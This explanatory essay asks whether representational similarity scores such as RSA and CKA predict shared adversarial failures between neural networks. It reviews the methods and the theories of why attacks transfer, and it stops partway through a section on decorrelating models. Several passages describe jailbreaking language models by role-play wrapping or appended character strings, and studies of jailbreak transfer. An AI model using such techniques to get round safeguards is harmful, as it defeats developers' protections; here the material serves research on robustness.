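# Does Representational Similarity Predict Shared Failures? Representational Similarity Analysis and Adversarial Vulnerability

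## The question and the argument behind it

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a brain and an artificial neural network, by measuring how far the same pairs of stimuli produce similar responses in both. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. A typical study presents the same stimuli, perhaps a few hundred photographs, to both systems and records their responses. For each system, researchers make a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of photographs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

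A high representational similarity score means that two systems treat largely the same inputs as alike or unlike. The score doesn't measure mistakes, but one might expect such systems to fail on the same inputs. The question is whether a high score justifies that prediction, which matters most for inputs designed to cause failure.

### Representations, attacks and transfer

In RSA, a representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a chosen layer of a network or region of a brain. For a network, this is a list of numbers, one per unit in the layer. Neuroscientists often use the word more strictly. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish activity that carries information about a feature from activity that the rest of the brain uses. Their example is a person deciding whether to eat an apple.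 An experimenter might read the apple's ripeness from a brain area that picks up spillover from another area but plays no part in the decision. On their account, the strongest evidence of use comes from intervening, for example by stimulating the area to see whether the choice changes. RSA doesn't intervene on activity, so it can't provide this kind of evidence.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can start with a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels correctly, then adjust the pixel values in the direction that raises the classifier's error until the label changes to "dog", though a person still sees the same cat. Formally, for a classifier f, an image x with true label y and a budget ε, an adversarial example is an image x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x) = y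 but f(x′) ≠ y. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, uses a budget of 16/255, so each colour value can change by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Text has no real equivalent of a change too small to notice. The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, in which an attacker gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse by wrapping the request in a role-play or appending a string of odd-looking characters. Harmless tasks can be attacked too. *BadThink* (2025), a paper on attacks against reasoning models, cites work in which minor changes to intermediate reasoning steps, including typos, caused cascades of errors. In a jailbreak, the model fails when it does what its developers trained it to refuse, and somebody has to judge when that has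 happened. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) sampled ten responses to every attack, had another language model grade each from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harm, and counted the attack as a success if the best response scored at least 0.5.

An attack transfers when an example made for one model (the source) also works against another (the target). The attacker needs no access to the target to make the example. Szegedy and colleagues first examined the effect in 2014, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Attacks can transfer between architectures, training sets and even kinds of algorithm. For instance, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that an example built for a neural network may also defeat a decision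 tree. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer one influential explanation, which is that models rely on highly predictive but brittle patterns in the data, and different models can learn the same patterns. These attacks change the input. An attacker who instead alters a network's internal activity directly should not expect the same alteration to work on another network, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that this holds even when the two networks compute exactly the same function.

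The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the target fails. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a standard attack built using the image network ResNet-50 succeeded 99.6% of the time against ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against VGG-16, another network of the same broad type, and 7.5% against ViT, whose architecture is quite different. A more elaborate attack with the same source model and budget reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. The transfer rate between two models therefore depends on the attack, whereas a similarity score is computed without reference to any attack.

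Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. An RSA score is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference.

Success rates from different papers are not always comparable either, because researchers use different denominators. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as the conditional probability that an example works on the target, given that it worked on the source. Other researchers use the joint probability that an example works on both, which also depends on how accurate the two models are and how strong the attack was on the source. Suppose an attack works on the source for half of the images, and 80% of those examples also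 work on the target. The conditional rate is 80%, but the joint rate is 40%.

### What sharing a weakness can mean

Two models can be equally fragile without sharing any failures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right half the time but may be wrong on entirely different questions. Matching error rates, or matching success rates under attack, therefore show only that two models are equally fragile.

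Failing on the same inputs is a separate property, and detecting it takes care because any two accurate models will agree on most inputs. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula for its baseline. Agreement above that baseline is evidence of shared failure.

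Requiring both networks to give the same wrong answer is stricter still. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) starts with images that both networks classify correctly and keeps only the attacks that fool the source network. If the source now labels a cat "dog", the target may answer "cat" (not fooled), "frog" (a different mistake) or "dog" (the same mistake). A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

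Whether it matters that models give the same wrong answer, or only that they fail on the same input, depends on how they are used. A company that runs a second model as a safety filter behind the first has a problem whenever both fail on the same input, whatever each outputs. Identical wrong answers are worse for someone who takes a majority vote among several models, because different wrong answers split the vote. In the argument about similarity scores, shared failure means failing on the same inputs.

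### Why a reliable predictor would be useful

Nobody can try every attack on a model before releasing it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that defences are mostly empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. Every new model with public weights also gives attackers another source model on which to prepare attacks, and deployed systems with similar architectures inherit its weaknesses even if nobody has probed those systems, as Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *AnchorRep*.

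Direct testing also takes a lot of computation and grading. To measure transfer among 20 language models, Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 adversarial prompts through every model ten times, which produced just over two million responses to grade. Those prompts covered only 33 known types of jailbreak. Their similarity scores needed 10,000 harmless prompts and no grading. If such a score could replace the attacks, a developer could check a new model against every public one in an afternoon or so. The developer would need access to both models' internal activity, which rules out most comparisons with closed commercial models. In 2025 Angell and colleagues wrote that the field had no principled way to predict when a jailbreak would transfer.

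People who rely on several models also worry that the models will make the same mistakes, even without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Shared developers and architectures explained part of this. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chooses models from different companies can still end up with near-duplicates.

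Shared errors can make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. These studies measured overlap using questions with known answers. A predictor based on representations would be most useful where the answers are unknown, or where the dangerous input has not yet been found.

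### The argument in premises

The step from a similarity score to a forecast of failure often goes unstated. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Two systems have a high similarity score.
2. A high similarity score means that the systems use the same features in the same way.
3. Systems that use the same features in the same way fail on the same inputs.
4. So these two systems will share failures.

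*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) defines a feature as a function that assigns each input a number for how strongly something appears in it. A system uses a feature if the feature affects its answer. The readout, the part of the system that turns a representation into an answer, determines which features are used.

Angell and colleagues come close to making the whole argument. They suppose that jailbreaks exploit some flaw in how a model represents its input, infer that models with similar representations have similar flaws, and expect attacks to transfer between them. Premise 3 appears by itself in earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, who hold that two decision makers with the same strategy should make errors on the same stimuli. They deny the converse, pointing out that Quicksort and Mergesort are different procedures that always return the same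 sorted list, so matching outputs do not establish a matching method. Springer and colleagues do infer similar methods from matching outputs, but from narrower evidence. When an attack built on one network makes another give the specific wrong answer the attack was aimed at, they take this to suggest that both networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

The sorting example shows that systems can fail together for different reasons, so a low similarity score does not guarantee that they will fail separately. The argument therefore cannot reassure someone who is choosing three models that should not all fail at once, because none of its premises establishes that dissimilar systems have separate failures.

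Premises 2 and 3 are hard to defend together, because each is more plausible on a different reading of "in the same way". On a loose reading, a high score might well be good evidence for premise 2, but two systems could meet that standard and still differ in the details that an attacker exploits. On a strict reading, the two systems must weigh every feature identically. Premise 3 is then nearly true by definition, but it is hard to see how a correlation between two tables of distances could establish that they do. The apple example from Pohl and colleagues shows part of the difficulty, since a pattern of activity can carry information that nothing downstream uses.

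A purely statistical version of the argument drops premises 2 and 3 and relies instead on an observation: among pairs of models already tested, higher similarity scores went with more transfer. We can therefore expect more transfer from a pair with a high score than from a pair with a low one, without referring to features or mechanisms. Published work does not always distinguish the two versions. Angell and colleagues first gave their paper a title claiming that similarity "predicts" transfer, then changed it to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which is a causal claim.

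### What would count against each version

Premise 2 is a general claim, so one well-documented pair of systems with a high score and different features is enough to refute it. The statistical version could still be true despite a fair number of such pairs, as long as they were rare among the models people actually build.

Testing premise 3 requires two systems as alike as training can make them. Waseda and colleagues trained pairs of image networks with the same architecture, data and initial weights, so they differed only through the randomness of training. On one dataset, about 20% of the targeted attacks that fooled the network they were built on led the other network to a different wrong answer. This counts against premise 3 if sharing failures means giving the same wrong answer, but not if failing on the same inputs is enough, because both networks failed in those cases. Waseda and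 colleagues attribute the different mistakes to the two networks using the same brittle features differently, which would leave premise 3 intact. That defence is legitimate only with independent evidence of how each network uses its features. Otherwise any difference in failures could be explained as a difference in use, and no experiment could count against the premise.

New pairs of models provide the decisive test of the statistical version. Wertheizer and colleagues correlated RSA scores with jailbreak transfer across about a dozen language models from three families. The rank correlation was +0.739 within families but −0.685 between them, so a rule learned from related models would have predicted the wrong direction for unrelated ones. A fair test also has to hold out whole models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, so both models in a held-out pair may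 already have appeared in other pairs used to learn the rule. To be useful, the score also has to predict better than family membership, which a developer usually knows without computing anything.

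## How representational similarity analysis works

The argument that similar representations predict shared failures starts from a high similarity score. Researchers make several choices before they compute that score, and different choices can give quite different scores for the same two systems.

### The matching problem

A researcher who wants to know whether monkeys and people represent objects in the same way cannot compare their brains neuron by neuron, because monkey neurons do not correspond one-to-one with human neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that there is no such correspondence even within a species, because individuals have different numbers of neurons.

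The instruments differ too. Electrodes in a monkey's brain record single neurons, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The units of an artificial network correspond to neither neurons nor voxels. Even two networks with the same architecture may end up with similar units in different positions if they started training from different random weights.

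One way around this is to fit a mapping, for example by predicting each voxel from a weighted sum of network units. Such mappings can be hard to establish and generally need a separate set of data (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*). RSA avoids them by comparing each system's responses with one another before comparing the systems, as Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed in *Representational similarity analysis*. The resulting tables have one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of how many neurons, voxels or units were measured. Psychologists had been analysing similarity in a related way since at least 1970.

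The monkey study, published the same year, applied the method to inferior temporal cortex, a late visual region that helps to recognise objects. Two monkeys and four people saw the same 92 images of isolated objects. The data came from 674 neurons in the monkeys and 316 voxels in each person. Across the 4,186 image pairs, the distances in the two species had a correlation of 0.49. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies within the animate one.

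Kriegeskorte and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for different kinds of image pairs. It was 0.51 among pairs of animate objects, 0.20 among pairs of inanimate objects and 0.19 for pairs with one of each. Among the 12 human faces it was −0.05, not significantly different from zero, though 12 images make only 66 pairs and a real correlation could easily be missed. The overall score of 0.49 therefore covers some stimuli on which the species agreed well and others on which they may not have agreed at all. These data don't support using the overall score to predict that monkeys and people would confuse the same two human faces.

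### From stimuli to a score

An RSA study starts with a choice of stimuli, which limits what the score can reveal. Images of ninety-two objects on plain backgrounds, for example, provide no information about how two systems respond to fog. If two properties of the images vary together, the score may also be high even though each system is responding to a different property.

The researchers then record the responses. For the monkeys, they measured each neuron's average firing rate over 140 milliseconds, starting 71 milliseconds after the image appeared. For an artificial network, they have to choose which layer to record, and a different layer may give a different score.

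Next comes a measure of distance between responses. For two responses x and y across p units, the Euclidean distance is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₚ − yₚ)²].

The 2008 monkey study used correlation distance instead, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two responses across units. The two measures can disagree sharply. For example, if two images barely activate a region, both responses are mostly noise. The Euclidean distance between the responses is small, but their correlation is near zero, so the correlation distance is near 1, as if the region distinguished the images well.

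The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is the table of these distances. Its diagonal is zero, because the distance from a response to itself is zero, and its upper half mirrors its lower half. With n stimuli, that leaves n(n − 1)/2 distinct distances. Many researchers compute the RSA score from two RDMs with Spearman's correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks. They do this because they expect the order of the distances to match between two systems, but not their exact sizes.

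A made-up example with four stimuli is small enough to do by hand. Equal distances each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–plane | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| dog–ship | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| cat–plane | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| cat–ship | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| plane–ship | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

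The average rank is 3.5. Subtracting it from every rank gives each pair one difference for system A and one for system B. Multiplying each pair's two differences and adding up the products gives 15.5. The squared differences add up to 15.5 for system A and 17 for system B, so Spearman's correlation is 15.5/√(15.5 × 17), or about 0.95.

A Pearson correlation on the raw distances would be 0.98. Methodologists now often prefer a variant of Spearman's correlation that breaks ties at random and averages the results, because the ordinary version favours models that predict many equal distances. The variant gives 0.89 here. All three are legitimate RSA scores for the same two systems.

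Most of the 0.95 comes from the split between animals and vehicles. A system C that made only this distinction, with one small distance for dog–cat and plane–ship and one large distance for every other pair, would still score 0.88 with A and 0.84 with B. Randomly shuffling B's distances only among pairs of the same kind (within a category or across categories) destroys any finer agreement, yet the score between A and B still averages 0.74.

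When a set of stimuli has an obvious division, such as animate versus inanimate, a high score may mean little more than that both systems make that division. The similarity in the monkey study went beyond this, since the correlation among animate images was about as high as the correlation across all images. Finer distances would matter to an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake one breed of dog for another, but they may contribute little to the overall score.

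### How high is high?

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of a brain region would not score 1. The noise ceiling estimates the score such a model would get. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) published software for the method in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. MRC CBU (2014), the Cambridge research unit where several of them worked, listed the noise ceiling among the software's new features.

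*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) explains the estimate's upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, researchers find the single RDM that correlates best, on average, with all the subjects' RDMs. With Pearson correlation, this is the average of the subjects' RDMs after each is rescaled to the same variance. The bound is too high because the average includes each subject's noise. For the lower bound, researchers leave out some subjects, average the other subjects' RDMs, and correlate that average with the RDMs of the subjects they left out.

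If the lower bound of the noise ceiling is 0.30, a network that scores 0.28 predicts a new person's RDM nearly as well as the average of other people's RDMs does. When a model reaches the ceiling, the data cannot rule it out, but it could still be wrong. Noisier recordings lower the ceiling and make it easier to reach.

Artificial networks normally give the same response each time they process the same image, so noise in the recordings can't explain a low score between two networks, and a noise ceiling of this kind is of little use. A better reference point is the score between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used such pairs to test similarity measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. A good measure should score the third layer of one network as most similar to the third layer of the other,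 but several established measures failed this test.

Two systems can have a fairly high score even when they are organised in clearly different ways. The 2008 monkey study also compared two regions of the human brain, inferior temporal cortex and early visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins. In inferior temporal cortex, pairs of images from opposite sides of the animate–inanimate boundary were on average 36 percentile points further apart than pairs from the same side. In early visual cortex, the difference was about 5 points. The two regions' distances still had a correlation of 0.38, probably because both reflect the shapes of the objects. The correlation between monkeys and people was not much higher, at 0.49.

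### Three other scores

Machine-learning researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Let X be a table of responses with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and Y the table for the other system. First subtract each column's average, so that every unit has an average response of zero. Linear CKA, the usual version, is then

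CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX has an entry for every pairing of a unit in one system with a unit in the other, and the entry is large if the two units respond to the same stimuli. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each system has a single unit, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two units.

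The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two tables of similarities between stimuli. So although the formula appears to compare units, which RSA was meant to avoid, CKA is closely related to RSA and uses similarities in place of distances. Under a simple assumption about noise, it equals one of the recommended ways of comparing RDMs.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of responses remain after rotating one of them to fit the other as well as possible. With the columns centred as before, and each table rescaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, it is

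d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ = √(2 − 2‖YᵀX‖⁎),

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖⁎ is the sum of a table's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions). If the systems have different numbers of units, columns of zeros make up the difference. The distance runs from 0, for a perfect fit, to √2. CKA's numerator is the sum of the same singular values squared, so a few strong shared directions count for more in CKA than in Procrustes distance.

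The mutual nearest-neighbor score depends only on which stimuli are closest together. For each stimulus i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first system and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the systems have in common:

m = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

In the example with four stimuli and k = 1, dog and cat are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, as are plane and ship, so the score is 1. The score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which is one third here but 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 images. With large stimulus sets, the score mostly reflects fine distinctions between similar stimuli. If every vehicle moved ten times further from every animal, an RSA score on the raw distances could change a lot, but the nearest-neighbour score would not change.

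### What leaves each score unchanged

A similarity score is useful only if it stays the same under changes that don't matter. For instance, swapping the positions of two units has no effect on what a network can do. Swaps are a special case of rotations and reflections, which mix units together but preserve every Euclidean distance between responses. Invertible linear maps are more general because they can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as another linear map could undo the change.

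| Score | Rotation or reflection | Scaling everything equally | Adding one fixed pattern to every response | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| RSA, cosine distance | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| RSA, correlation distance | can change | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
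| Procrustes, centred and rescaled | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the results for rotation and equal scaling, for both RSA with Euclidean distance and linear CKA. Correlation distance behaves differently because it subtracts the average across units, which a rotation can change. For example, the responses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation distance of 1.5. A half-turn that reverses the signs of the first and third units changes the responses to (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their correlation distance falls to 0.5. The Euclidean and cosine distances stay the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg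 and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation with either correlation or cosine distance, which is correct for correlation distance but not for cosine distance.

The last column matters most for predicting failures. For example, if two units respond to three stimuli with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the distances between the responses are 1, 2 and about 2.2. Multiplying the first unit's response by ten changes the distances to 10, 2 and about 10.2, and their Spearman correlation with the original distances is only 0.5. But if the next layer divides its weight on that unit by ten, the network gives the same answer as before to every input. The original and altered networks therefore share every failure, adversarial or otherwise, even though their RSA score is 0.5.

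Some similarity scores stay the same under any invertible linear map, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that these scores are uninformative when a system has at least as many units as there are stimuli. With 92 images and 674 neurons, for example, a linear map can turn the 92 responses into almost any other 92 responses, including random ones, so real data and noise would get the same score. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to develop the same large directions of variation, and a score that ignores stretching discards this information.

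Schütt and colleagues note that the full table of distances captures what information is available to any linear decoder, meaning any readout that takes a weighted sum of the units. Two systems with identical Euclidean RDMs therefore make the same information available to these decoders, but their actual readouts may use different parts of it.

### New stimuli, new subjects and false matches

The entries of an RDM are not independent. In the example, the response to the dog affects three of the six distances, so an odd response to it would distort half the table. An ordinary significance test for correlations would wrongly treat the six distances as separate observations, so researchers instead shuffle the names of the stimuli in one system and see how often a random naming scores as high as the true one. Four stimuli allow 24 namings, and only the true one reaches 0.95, so the p-value is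 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four stimuli. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 10,000 random namings for their 92 images.

Shuffling tests only whether two tables are related at all. Most researchers want to know more, such as whether one model would still score higher than another with different people and images. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing data, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the results indicates how much the score might vary if someone repeated the experiment.

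Researchers resample people to generalize to new people, and images to generalize to new images. Resampling both at once overestimates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by running three bootstraps (people only, images only, and both) and combining the variances so that the excess cancels. They tested their methods on simulated data from deep networks and on real recordings from people and mice. Bootstrap tests still gave too many false positives with fewer than about 20 subjects.

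When RSA compares networks, the models take the place of human subjects, so a study of six models has a sample size of six, however many images it uses. Generalizing to adversarial images is a harder problem. A bootstrap over photographs supports conclusions about other photographs of the same kind, but attackers search for adversarial images instead of drawing them at random from that population. A narrow error bar on an RSA score therefore doesn't show that the score would hold on attacked images.

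Noise also tends to make measured distances too large, because random errors in two responses nearly always push them further apart when there are many units. A correlation between RDMs is unaffected if the excess is the same for every pair, but if some stimuli produce noisier responses than others, the order of the distances can change and bias the score. A common remedy is to measure the difference between two responses twice, on separate recordings, and multiply the two results. The errors are independent, so they cancel on average, and two responses that are identical apart from noise get an average distance of zero.

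CKA has a worse problem when there are few stimuli and many units. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for the score between two tables of unrelated random numbers. For N stimuli, with P₁ units in one system and P₂ in the other, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ √[P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) × P₂/(P₂ + N + 1)].

Pure noise gets a CKA score of 0.01 with 10,000 stimuli and 100 units in each system, but 0.99 with 100 stimuli and 10,000 units. Noise with the dimensions of the 2008 monkey study would score about 0.82. CKA inflates the score because it includes the diagonal of each similarity table, which holds every stimulus's similarity to itself and is large in any system with many units. RSA leaves the diagonal out, so it avoids this bias. A debiased version of CKA also removes the bias, and its scores can fall slightly below zero.

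Murphy and colleagues tested both versions of CKA on real data, comparing two image networks with human brain recordings from fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that each went with the wrong image. Standard CKA was only slightly lower for the shuffled fMRI data than for the real data, and no lower for MEG. The debiased score was zero for shuffled data, slightly positive for real fMRI data and still about zero for real MEG data. Without the shuffled control, readers could have taken the standard scores as evidence that both networks matched both kinds of recording.

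## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

Whether a similarity score can predict transfer depends on why an attack built on one model works on another. Several explanations have been proposed, and they differ on what the two models must share. The best-known experiments date from 2013 to 2021 and mostly used networks that are small by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added a new explanation and some complications.

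### Shared directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half, trained two networks with different architectures on one half, and trained a third on the other. For each network, they then looked for the smallest changes to the test images that would make it misclassify all of them.

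These minimal changes transferred poorly. About 5.9% of the examples built on a network trained on the first half of the images fooled a network of the same shape trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the figure rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7% errors. The enlarged attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time between the two networks trained on the same images, but only 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. Sharing data seemed to matter more than sharing an architecture, though three networks are too few to be sure.

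Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie close to every one of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) objected in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this makes transfer hard to explain, because there would be no reason to expect very irregular networks to misclassify the same isolated points. They proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear.

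Suppose a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging attack shifts every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This changes the total by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is 784εm. If the weights are all about the same size, random shifts of ε mostly cancel out and typically change the total by 28εm.

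The same arithmetic can explain transfer. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's on only 60% of the pixels. The attack then pushes the second model's output in the intended direction on 60% of the pixels and in the opposite direction on 40%, for a net change of about 157εm. That is still more than five times the typical effect of noise. An attack can therefore work without precisely matching the second model's weights, so two models that are only somewhat alike could share many failures.

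Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they built adversarial examples against a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, though some digits are easier to confuse than others. The gap between the two shallow models supports the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the RBF network also behaved partly linearly, but they accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

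### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues trace the similarity between different models' weights to the training data. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and shift every feature f so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to be positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

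Ear shape might be a robust feature of cats. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as well, but changing each pixel by a few intensity levels could reverse that prediction. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between the two features.

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They chose a new class for each image, at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as turning every dog into a "cat". They altered each image slightly until a standard network put it in the new class, then labelled it with that class. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

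| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The networks had learned something true about dogs from images in which the only evidence for the label "dog" was a small adversarial change. Gabriel Goh objected that some robust information leaks into the random version, and he found that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from it. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem, because a network that learned from it what dogs look like to people would call real dogs "cat", which would lower its score.

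If different models learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features in one model should reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a fixed-rule dataset made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on ordinary photographs, the more often attacks from ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This result is consistent with shared features causing the transfer, but five architectures and one source model are limited evidence.

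A result by Preetum Nakkiran, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss, supports the same conclusion. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that training on them did not produce a good classifier. So some adversarial examples are quirks of a single model, and those that transfer seem more likely to contain patterns from the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because researchers extracted them from supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. If their usefulness depends on the training method, two models trained on the same data would not necessarily share them.

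### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage a small attack does to a model it was not built for. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and its input gradient is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest. Let ĝ be the source's gradient at some image, g the target's gradient at the same image, and θ the angle between them. An attacker who may move the image a distance ε follows the source's gradient, and the target's loss rises by roughly the overlap between that step and its own gradient:

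δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖

Δℓ ≈ g · δ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

An attack built directly on the target would have θ = 0 and add ε‖g‖ to the loss, so cos θ is the fraction of that increase that transfers. If cos θ is 0.3, the transferred attack adds 30% as much loss, and an attacker would need a change about 3.3 times as large to match the direct attack. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that minimal changes rarely transferred but larger ones often did.

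The formula can also explain why transfer sometimes works better in one direction than the other. The angle is the same in both directions, but ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient, so attacks do more damage when they transfer from the model with smaller gradients to the model with larger ones.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines and models that detect Android malware. In the malware task, the attacker could add at most 30 features to a malicious app and remove none. They used linear classifiers, small neural networks and several other kinds of model, and trained the source and target on separate data. When the angle between the source and target gradients was smaller, the attacks on the two models were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to doing as much damage as a direct one. Attacks built on simpler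 source models generally transferred better, which they attribute to a smoother loss that depends less on the particular training sample.

Gradient size was less useful for comparing different kinds of models. Within one kind, larger gradients meant greater vulnerability, but a logistic classifier had the largest gradients without being the most vulnerable.

The derivation assumes that the gradient barely changes during the attack. Modern attacks take many steps and may alter the image at each one to avoid depending too much on the source model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a more elaborate attack transferred far better than a standard one between the same two models. The angle at the original image is the same for both attacks, so it can't account for the difference. The formula also doesn't explain why two models' gradients align. The linear explanation and non-robust features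 are both proposed reasons for that alignment, so they are compatible with the formula.

### Making models less alike, or more robust

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, such as shared training data. In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) therefore changed the similarity directly. They first trained pairs of digit classifiers while forcing their weights apart, but this had no effect on transfer. The activity in a late layer of one network remained almost a linear function of the activity in the other, however far apart the weights were.

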